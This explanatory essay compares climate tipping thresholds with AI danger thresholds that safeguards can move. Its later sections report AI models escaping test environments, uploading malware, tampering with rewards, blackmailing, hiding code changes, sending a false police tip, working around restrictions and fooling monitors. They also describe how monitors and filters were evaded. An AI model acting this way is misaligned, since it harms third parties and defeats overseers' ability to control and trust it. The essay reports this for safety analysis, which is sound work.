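# When safety investment moves the danger threshold: AI competition compared with climate tipping points

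## What is a danger threshold, and why does it help cooperation when it is fixed and known?

A danger threshold is a level of activity, or of technical capability, above which a catastrophe becomes certain or possible. The best-known examples come from climate science. The large polar ice sheets would be lost above some concentration of carbon dioxide, which one widely discussed estimate places between 350 and 550 parts per million, but nobody knows the exact level. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a similar threshold, a level of capability at which a system could do catastrophic harm if its developers failed to control it or to keep it from people who would misuse it. In both cases, several parties each gain from activity that brings them all closer to the threshold, and all of them suffer if that activity goes too far.

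Climate models usually treat the threshold as a physical fact, which countries can avoid crossing but cannot move. AI may differ, because a developer that invests in alignment research (work on making a system reliably do what its makers intend), security or careful deployment may raise the level of capability at which its systems become dangerous. Economists call a threshold exogenous, or fixed, if the players' choices cannot move it, and endogenous if they can.

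Most of the theory concerns fixed thresholds. According to this theory, if the players know where the threshold lies and the catastrophe is bad enough, they only need to agree on how to hold back, without having to force one another to do it. Most of this advantage disappears when the location of the threshold is uncertain.

Game theory describes such situations by listing the players, their possible choices, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, though the outcome may not be good for anyone. In a collective-risk game, all players lose if their combined conduct crosses a danger threshold.

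### A game with two players

Suppose two players each choose an activity level from 0 to 10 and earn 1 per unit. If their total exceeds 8, a catastrophe occurs and each loses 14.

If both choose 4, the total is exactly 8, no catastrophe follows, and each earns 4. A player who went up to 10 would earn 10 and lose 14, ending at minus 4. A player who cut back would earn less. So (4, 4) is an equilibrium. But (10, 10) is also an equilibrium, in which each player earns 10, loses 14 and ends at minus 4. Neither player can prevent the catastrophe alone, because the other's 10 units already exceed 8. A player who gave up all activity would still lose the 14 and would earn nothing.

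Both prefer (4, 4), and neither has any reason to cheat on it. What each needs is confidence that the other will choose 4 too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Talk is useful in it, because once the other player believes a promise to choose 4, keeping the promise is also the best thing to do. (Unequal splits such as 3 and 5 are equilibria as well, so the players may still quarrel over shares.)

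Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 16, so its average is still 8. Each extra unit of activity raises the probability of catastrophe by one sixteenth. The player who adds it gains 1 and has an expected loss of 14/16, or 0.875, so adding it is worthwhile. The other player has the same expected loss and gains nothing, but the player adding the unit doesn't take that into account. Both players therefore choose 10, whatever they expect of each other. Catastrophe is then certain and each ends at minus 4, although both would have done better if both had chosen 0.

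This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has one best choice regardless of what the other does, but when both make that choice, they end up worse off than they could have been. The table shows each player's expected payoff for a few pairs of choices.

| Choices of A and B | Threshold known to be 8 | Threshold anywhere from 0 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | −3 and −3 |
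| 10 and 0 | −4 and −14 | 1.25 and −8.75 |
| 10 and 4 | −4 and −10 | −2.25 and −8.25 |
| 10 and 10 | −4 and −4 | −4 and −4 |

The average threshold and the size of the loss are the same in both columns. When the threshold is known, the step from 8 to 9 triggers the whole loss of 14, so no player wants to take it. When the threshold is uncertain, the expected loss is spread over sixteen steps, and each step adds so little that the player who takes it still expects to gain.

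Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss were either 7 or 21 with equal odds, a player who cares only about average payoffs would do the same calculation as above, using the average loss of 14.

### Barrett's treaty model

The economist Scott Barrett (2013) applied this reasoning to international agreements in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Earlier theorists were pessimistic about climate treaties because every country benefits from the others' emission cuts whether or not it makes its own. They assumed that damage grows smoothly with emissions, but Barrett added a threshold at which damage jumps.

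In his model N identical countries each choose how much to cut. A country that cuts by q, when all countries together cut by Q, receives bQ − cq²/2. Here b is the benefit to each country of one more unit of cuts by anyone, through slower gradual warming, and c sets how steeply the cost of a country's own cuts rises. If Q falls short of a threshold T, every country also loses X. (Climate models usually count restraint rather than activity, so the players have to reach the threshold instead of staying below it. The logic is the same.)

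A country that thinks only of itself and of gradual warming cuts by b/c. If all countries jointly did what was best for gradual warming, each would cut by bN/c. Staying clear of the cliff requires T/N from each, which Barrett takes to be more than either. His two main conditions then simplify to:

- avoiding catastrophe is worth it for the group if X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − bN/c)²
- avoiding catastrophe is an equilibrium if X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)²

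In Barrett's numerical example there are 20 countries, b and c equal 1, and the threshold is 600, so each country's share is 30. The group should avoid the catastrophe if it would cost each country at least (30 − 20)²/2 = 50. Each country will do its share if the others do theirs, as long as the catastrophe would cost it at least (30 − 1)²/2 = 420.5. Above 420.5, countries face a coordination game, and a treaty can secure full participation just by settling who does what. Between 50 and 420.5, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett found no loss in that range for which an ordinary treaty would avert the catastrophe. So a known threshold helps only if the catastrophe is large compared with the cost of avoiding it. In this example, the loss must be more than eight times the minimum that would justify the effort for the group.

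Barrett then let the threshold lie anywhere between 590 and 610. This changes very little for the group, which should remove the risk entirely if the loss is at least 55, but it changes a great deal for a single country. The country's last unit of cuts costs 30.5, brings back 1 in slower warming, and lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 1/20, so the country will make that cut only if the loss is at least 29.5 × 20 = 590. With a range of 550 to 650, the loss must be at least 3,150 for the single country and 78 for the group. (Barrett's own table gives much higher figures for the single country, 8,703 and 9,923, which do not seem to follow from his payoff function, but the direction of the result is the same.) He concluded that uncertainty about the threshold can make countries want to do more collectively but cause them to do less.

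### What people do in the laboratory

Collective-risk games got their name from a 2008 experiment that predates this theory. Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without communicating. If the account reached €120, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, each lost everything with probability 0.9. Everyone paying €2 every round is an equilibrium that leaves each player with €20, but everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, worth €4 each on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

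Barrett attributes most of this failure to the ban on communication, and works out what a treaty would have done. Suppose all six players agree to pay €20 each, and then one withdraws. The remaining five do best by paying €84 between them, which is just enough to make the sixth willing to supply the missing €36. Withdrawing would therefore leave a player with €4 instead of €20, so nobody withdraws. The argument requires the five to commit before the sixth moves, and Barrett defends this by the principle of customary law that treaties bind their parties.

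In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten and could make non-binding proposals and pledges before they acted. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Members of a group that split the task evenly earned €12.50 each, while members of a group that did nothing lost €4 each. A separate endowment covered that loss. The other treatments made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both. Ten groups played each version.

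| Treatment | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The two failures under a known threshold each came from a single player who bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when it was known. Groups proposed higher targets under uncertainty, about 166 chips on average, but then bought fewer than half that number. Contributions stayed above the zero that theory predicts, mainly because many players bought the ten cheap chips and stopped. These purchases made almost no difference to the outcome, since nine of the ten groups fell below even the lowest possible threshold and the tenth still faced a 93%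 chance of catastrophe.

In the model behind these experiments, uncertainty about the threshold is too great to sustain cooperation when the range of possible values is wider than the loss from catastrophe divided by a player's net saving from withholding the last unit of effort. In the two-player game this limit is 14/1 = 14, so a range 16 wide is just beyond it. If the threshold had lain between 2 and 14, one more unit would have brought an expected loss of 14/12, or about 1.17, to the player who added it. That is more than the saving of 1, so stopping at a safe total of 2 would have been an equilibrium.

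Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for this line using the same chips and payoffs, which put it at a range of 15.8 chips. When the threshold could fall anywhere within a range of 10 chips (145 to 155), four groups in ten avoided catastrophe for certain, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20 chips, no group avoided it. Cooperation collapsed between the two ranges, as the theory predicts, although even at 10 chips most groups did not contribute enough to be certain of avoiding catastrophe.

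This suggests that better science could restore cooperation by narrowing the range. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a more realistic version, in which the better information arrives late. Their 240 participants played Milinski's ten-round game with pledges added. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Of the groups that knew the threshold from the start, 90% reached $120, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain, 40% of those given a wide warning ($84 to $156) and 70% of those given a narrow one ($108 to $132). The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically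 significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups in each treatment, and only 20% of the groups given the narrow warning reached the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later, larger experiment by the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, with 750 people in groups of five. It finds that groups don't always meet a threshold even when they know where it is. Every group met a known threshold of 100 tokens, half of the players' combined total, but only 64% met a known threshold of 150. At 150, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 10 of 40 tokens, against 4 if nobody contributes, so the safe equilibrium is only slightly better. When groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150. Other groups started with a range of 50 to 150 and learned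 halfway through that the threshold was much higher than they had thought. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 28% to 36% reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was.

The information in these experiments is free, but *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models players who can pay to learn where an uncertain threshold lies and act on what they learn. Paying for the information raises the group's chance of success in some conditions and lowers it in others. When players share the information within the group, it becomes a collective good, and groups start to succeed at lower levels of risk.

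All of this work assumes that nobody can move the threshold. Barrett describes the opportunity to coordinate as "a gift from Mother Nature", and in the laboratory the experimenter or a random draw sets the threshold. Players can avoid it, learn about it, or hear that it is nearer than they believed, but they cannot change where it is. This assumption is open to question for the real climate and more doubtful still for AI development, where players may be able to spend some of their effort on raising the threshold.

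## Is a climate tipping point really outside the players' control?

A climate tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a change in some part of the Earth keeps itself going. Scientists usually express it as a rise in average global temperature since pre-industrial times. The top of Greenland's ice sheet is cold because it is high. As warming melts it, the surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so the ice melts faster and the surface sinks further. Below a critical height, the ice sheet will collapse even if the warming stops or reverses. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by a large group of climate scientists, puts the threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of warming. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. The collapse would take 1,000 to 10,000 years and raise sea level by about 7 metres.

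The threshold depends on things like the ice's thickness, the shape of the land beneath it and snowfall. Emission cuts limit how warm the world gets, but they don't change how much warming the ice can withstand. In the two-player game, they would lower the players' total and leave the threshold at 8.

A new estimate doesn't move the threshold either. In 2023 the upper end of the estimated range for Greenland's threshold was 3.0°C, and scientists raised it to 3.4°C after new modelling. The revision reflected what they had learned about the ice sheet and did not make it any safer.

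Real thresholds are less strict than those in the games in one respect. A slow system such as an ice sheet can survive going above its threshold briefly and by a small amount. According to a mathematical result that Abrams and colleagues use, if the time above the threshold doubles, the peak excess must be a quarter as large to keep the risk the same. So if an ice sheet could survive a peak of 0.4°C above its threshold over 100 years, it could survive a peak of only 0.1°C over 200 years. Fast systems, such as coral reefs, leave much less time to bring the temperature back down.

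The table gives the estimates of Abrams and colleagues for five systems, with some of the other influences they discuss.

| System | Warming at which it may tip | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0–1.5°C | Overfishing, pollution, acidification |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4°C | Cooling if the Atlantic circulation weakens |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3°C (0.5°C as a precautionary limit) | Changes in ocean circulation around Antarctica |
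| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4–8.0°C | Speed of warming, meltwater |
| Amazon rainforest | 2–6°C from warming alone, perhaps 1.5°C with deforestation | Deforestation |

### Cases in which people move the threshold

The Amazon is the clearest exception. Its trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and the water falls as rain downwind. In some places the forest generates up to half of its own rain. Clearing trees in one area therefore dries out forest elsewhere, and drier forest tolerates less warming.

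Wunderling, Sakschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold*, estimated the size of this effect. They divided the Amazon basin into cells roughly 100 kilometres across, each either forested or treeless. A cell kept its forest only if its yearly rainfall and the severity of its dry season stayed within limits based on the conditions its trees had adapted to. A cell that lost its forest passed less moisture to the cells downwind, which could then lose theirs.

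Without deforestation, the threshold was 3.7–4.0°C of warming, and passing it put up to a third of the Amazon forest at risk. With 22–28% of the forest cleared, the threshold fell to 1.5–1.9°C, and 62–77% of the area changed state. Losses that spread from cell to cell caused 99% of the changes in the runs with deforestation. When the researchers held deforestation near its present level, which they estimated at about 15%, they found no large-scale transition. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Deforestation lowers threshold for Amazon degradation to below 2°C warming* (2026), a press release on the same study, puts the loss so far at 17–18%, which is closer to the critical range of 22–28%.

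The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The model uses climate data from a single Earth system model and an old deforestation scenario that assumes almost no effort to stop the clearing. Abrams and colleagues also cite a simulation that treats storms in more detail, in which rainfall was less sensitive to deforestation, though it covered only a short period.

People can also raise this threshold again by restoring forest, which brings back some of the lost rain. Whether a threshold counts as movable depends partly on which activity the players are measuring. Physics fixes which combinations of warming and deforestation are safe, and people choose only the combination. But a climate treaty that counts only emissions addresses only warming, and the warming threshold falls whenever someone clears more forest.

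Speed matters too, at least for the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). The AMOC is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. If the surface water becomes too warm or too fresh, it is too light to sink.

*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) reports climate model runs in which carbon dioxide rose to about four times its pre-industrial level at three speeds. When it rose by 5 or 2.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) began to collapse at about 2°C of warming. The real concentration has risen by 2.6 ppm a year over the past decade. When it rose by only 0.5 ppm a year in the model, the circulation was still stable at 5.5°C. Under slow warming, the deep water had time to become lighter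 along with the surface water, and stronger evaporation and shrinking sea ice kept the Atlantic salty.

These figures are not a forecast, because the researchers added a constant flow of fresh water to the North Atlantic, where they consider the circulation in their model too stable without it. Under a middling emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with this flow but recovered with a smaller one. Slower change is also not always safer. *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model* (Soons, Grafke and colleagues, 2025) studies a much simpler model in which conditions pass a critical boundary for a time and then return. In that model, faster change could prevent a collapse, because the sudden freshening of the North Atlantic caused currents to bring in more salt from the subtropics.

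If van Westen and colleagues are right, emission cuts keep the circulation away from its threshold and, by slowing the warming, also raise the temperature at which a collapse would begin. Unlike forest protection, though, this doesn't give countries a second tool alongside restraint, since it comes from the same emission cuts. The slow run is also far from any realistic policy, because it took 1,750 years, with carbon dioxide rising at about a fifth of today's rate.

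Finally, one tipping system can move the threshold of another. Meltwater from Greenland can slow the Atlantic circulation, which shifts tropical rainfall. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that the southern Amazon may then receive more rain and the northern Amazon less. Of the 20 interactions that Abrams and colleagues assessed, 15 make the affected system less stable, four make it more stable and one is unclear. In the simulations of *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025), most cascades of three or more systems occurred within 2°C of warming, and the collapse of an ice sheet triggered most cascades.

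No country would use these interactions as a policy. Because of them, crossing one threshold may bring others closer, which would make the first crossing more harmful than it looks. Abrams and colleagues judge that the size and speed of warming still matter more than the interactions, which take time to unfold.

### Reflecting sunlight and adapting to the damage

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Greenland's ice would still tip at the same temperature, so this is different from moving the threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. The world would be cooler for any given amount of carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide would remain, so the warming would return if the reflecting stopped. The oceans would also keep acidifying, and Abrams and colleagues warn that acidification alone could tip reef ecosystems at carbon dioxide concentrations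 above 500 ppm.

Adaptation, such as building sea walls or moving towns inland, reduces the loss once the threshold is crossed, but it changes neither the temperature nor the threshold. That reduction is limited. Abrams and colleagues expect that tipping points could make small island states uninhabitable, and that a change as fast as the collapse of a monsoon might leave too little time to adapt.

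The distinction matters for cooperation. In Barrett's 20-country example, each country will do its share only if it would lose at least 420.5 in a catastrophe. If adaptation reduced that loss from 500 to 400 at no cost, avoiding the catastrophe would still be well worth it for the group, but individual countries would no longer have enough incentive to do their share. Solar geoengineering would make cooperation easier in this model. If it reliably replaced a sixth of the emission cuts needed to avoid the catastrophe, also at no cost, the loss needed to sustain cooperation would fall from 420.5 to 288. In a treaty based on emissions, masking the warming therefore has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

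That calculation assumes that countries go on making the remaining cuts. Many critics doubt they will, and fear that the mere prospect of reflecting sunlight will weaken efforts to reduce emissions. People usually call this problem moral hazard, although *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* prefers "crowding out". It calls the effect "clearly real" and expects vested interests to use the technology as one more excuse for doing too little. However, *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that opposing research increases the risks of both climate change and the technology itself.

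The experimental evidence gives the critics limited support. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied the effectiveness and certainty of solar geoengineering in a social dilemma experiment. Having the option of using geoengineering generally increased cooperation on emission cuts. But in an earlier geoengineering game, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) found that the anticipation of moral hazard undermined efforts to limit climate change.

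Opinion surveys point the same way as Cherry and colleagues' experiment. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* found that a short, balanced message has little effect on public support for emission cuts. In a comment on the study, Corry (2025) accepted this finding but disputed the conclusion that moral hazard should therefore not discourage research, because public opinion may not determine how much countries cut. His objection seems fair, since the evidence makes it less likely that hearing about solar geoengineering will weaken ordinary people's support for cuts, but reveals little about how governments or fossil fuel companies would respond.

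### How far the contrast with AI holds

Most climate thresholds are close to fixed for countries negotiating over the next few decades. These countries can decide how much the world warms, and to some extent how fast, but they have no practical way to make an ice sheet withstand more warming. The Amazon's threshold, however, could fall by about 2°C, or recover, depending on what people do to the forest.

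Even in the Amazon, the countries that can move the threshold are mostly different from those whose emissions bring warming closer to it. Every large emitter contributes to the warming, but the deforestation takes place in the countries of the Amazon basin, above all in Brazil. Other countries can pay for forest protection or press for it, but they can't carry it out themselves. An AI developer may be able to both approach the threshold and move it, since the company that builds a more capable system can also do the research that makes the system safer.

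Measures that raise a climate threshold also have a natural limit. Protecting and restoring the Amazon can at best bring its threshold back to roughly what it would have been without deforestation, which Wunderling and colleagues put at 3.7–4.0°C. AI has no undisturbed state that would set such a limit, so if safety research works as its supporters hope, it could keep raising the danger threshold as systems become more capable.

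## What moves the point where AI becomes dangerous?

The danger from an AI system depends on what the system can do, what it or its users try to do, and what could stop them. Developers can influence the last two, so the danger threshold for AI is at least partly movable.

Suppose that a system at capability level 5, with no safeguards, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that each further level makes the chance ten times higher. If people will accept a chance of at most 1 in 1,000, the danger threshold is level 5. If the developer then adds a safeguard that prevents nine in ten catastrophes, the chance at every level falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises to level 6.

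| Safeguards | Chance at level 5 | Chance at level 6 | Chance at level 7 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6 |
| Two that fail independently | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Two that fail in the same cases | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6 |

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real system, but the difference between the last two rows matters because real safeguards sometimes share a weakness.

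Moving the threshold is different from finding it or approaching it more slowly. An evaluation (a test of what a model can do and how it behaves) might show that a safeguard stops only five catastrophes in ten. Like the new estimate for Greenland's ice sheet, this would change what people know but not the danger itself. A developer that waits a year before building a level 6 system postpones the danger, but the same table will apply a year later. Testing and waiting give people the knowledge and time to build better safeguards, but the threshold moves only if they build them.

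### Different dangers have different thresholds

People could misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. A model could also do serious harm that nobody asked for, which researchers call loss of control. This could happen, for example, inside AI companies, whose staff give models wide access to code and data. In a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the danger that a model could use such access to manipulate the company's systems or decisions, such as by altering the results of safety research.

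| Danger | Measures that raise the threshold |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Filters, restricted access, protection against theft, outside defences |
| Loss of control | Alignment training, isolated test environments, monitoring |
| Internal use | Alignment training, monitoring of the company's own agents, limits on their access |

A model can be below one of these thresholds and above another. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking doesn't stop a model from tampering with its developer's research. A single number, such as a test score or the amount of computing power used in training, would not show which thresholds the model had crossed, and it would be the same whether the filters were on or off.

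Even a single danger can vary in severity. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, summarises its May 2026 risk report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

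### Alignment training

Alignment training lowers the chance that a capable model will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Some of the clearest evidence that training matters comes from an experiment that deliberately made a model behave worse, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models learn many of their skills by attempting tasks for rewards, and some tasks have flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the work. Researchers trained a model on 80 of these flawed tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model from before this training and several public Claude models all behaved much better.

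Safety improvements can fix one harmful behaviour without preventing others. In earlier Anthropic tests, models resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this partly to online text that portrays AI as evil and reported that newer models no longer did it. But in later case studies by Anthropic, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

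The most serious failures came to light in the summer of 2026. In a September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

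In a replica of this kind of exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced biased reasoning. It is unclear how far the newer models' improvement carries over to real networks. In the company's simulations, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

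In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a milder set of cases, in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, they submitted a sensitive form and accessed data that was behind a fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) covers one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them almost three months later.

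Anthropic described most of these cases as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the impact minimal. But the Philadelphia tip came from a routine exercise on randomly chosen web pages, so this persistence isn't confined to hacking tests. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the company acknowledged its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

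METR found a similar pattern across companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. So the evidence of misalignment so far is mostly of models overreaching to finish a task, and much less of models pursuing their own goals.

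### Security of model weights and test environments

A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's filters or monitors, so protecting the weights keeps those other safeguards in place. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It is hard to tell how much such measures raise the threshold, because when they succeed there is no theft to observe.

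Failures are easier to see in test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). In Anthropic's four incidents, the models did not have to escape because their environments were already connected to the internet. The company believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

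Some tests deliberately connected models to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so when it tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 with the usual filters off. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

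Isolation makes a badly behaved model less dangerous without making it behave better. It protects people only as long as the model can't break out, and the OpenAI case suggests this will get harder to guarantee.

### Misuse filters and restricted access

The Claude Mythos models illustrate two ways of limiting misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was far better at hacking than earlier models. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public and relied mainly on filters to limit misuse. The filters send requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model and notify the user (Fortune, 2026). In effect, Anthropic judged that the filters had raised the misuse threshold enough for a general release.

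There is some evidence that the filters work. When Anthropic checked the records of its three main hacking incidents, it found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all of them.

Soon after the June release, however, the Mythos-class models went offline because the government was concerned that people who bypassed the safeguards could use them to find software vulnerabilities. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. If so, the flaw in the safeguards made little difference to the misuse threshold, which depends on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August.

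### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch harmful actions whatever their cause. A live monitor can block an action before the model carries it out, while an offline monitor reviews the records afterwards. When Anthropic tested both kinds on its three main incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The offline monitors caught two of the incidents but missed the worst, the Mythos 5 attack. They relied on the model's written reasoning, which claimed that everything was simulated, so they also treated the attack as simulated. This resembles the last row of the table, since the monitors failed because of the same bias that alignment training had failed to remove.

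METR found that monitoring at the four companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

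This protection lasts only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity directly, so it could offer a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. But when Anthropic applied such methods to the Mythos 5 attack, it got only weak evidence on whether the model's statements matched its internal state. There were hints that the two were sometimes inconsistent, or that the model sounded more confident than it was.

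### Defences outside the AI companies

The measures so far protect people only from the models of the developer that adopts them, while outside defences work against every model. When a software maker fixes a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whichever company's AI they use.

Anthropic used the restricted release of Mythos Preview partly for this purpose. Under Project Glasswing, the selected organisations used the model to secure their own software. How much this helps defenders depends on what a model does best. Defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, while attackers can also exploit known flaws that users have not yet patched. A model that is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them would therefore favour attackers.

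Outside defences are also slow. A software update protects only the computers whose owners install it, and biological defences such as vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute.

### How the threshold falls

Openly releasing a model's weights lowers the misuse threshold most directly. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and the developer cannot undo the release. The only remaining protections are the effects of alignment training, which users can alter with further training, and whatever outside defences exist.

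Better tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power for each answer. If a rule measures capability by the initial training alone, the threshold falls as these techniques improve. (One could equally say that the threshold stays put and the capability rises. As with the Amazon, the answer depends on what people choose to measure.)

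Wider autonomy has a similar effect. When a model only answers questions, a person has to act on its answers and may notice that something is wrong. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, the model worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, with no person taking part between actions.

The threshold can also fall because safeguards fail to keep up. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. The repairs made the training safer, while the freeze alone only slowed development. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

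The threshold falls when an attacker finds a way past a filter, but if the developer finds that a filter was never on, the threshold was already lower than the developer believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case of the second kind. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had increased the real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps were more likely than it had thought.

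### Why the threshold is hard to find

Tests have become less reliable guides to where the threshold is. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios such as murder and financial crime, the model's responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic therefore did not treat the results as a reliable guide to real behaviour, according to a passage of the model's safety documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

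Tests can also miss situations that nobody thought to include. The pre-release tests of Mythos 5 showed no sign of the behaviour seen in the hacking incidents. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Testers often switch off a model's filters to measure what it can do, and the attacks on real systems happened during tests of this kind.

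Risk assessments also go out of date. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's warning about small rogue deployments, seven months later, concerned newer models and several companies, so the two findings do not conflict. But an assessment of one generation of models is little help in judging the next. METR now proposes periodic assessments of whole companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends separate analyses of whether agents are misaligned, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much they speed up AI research.

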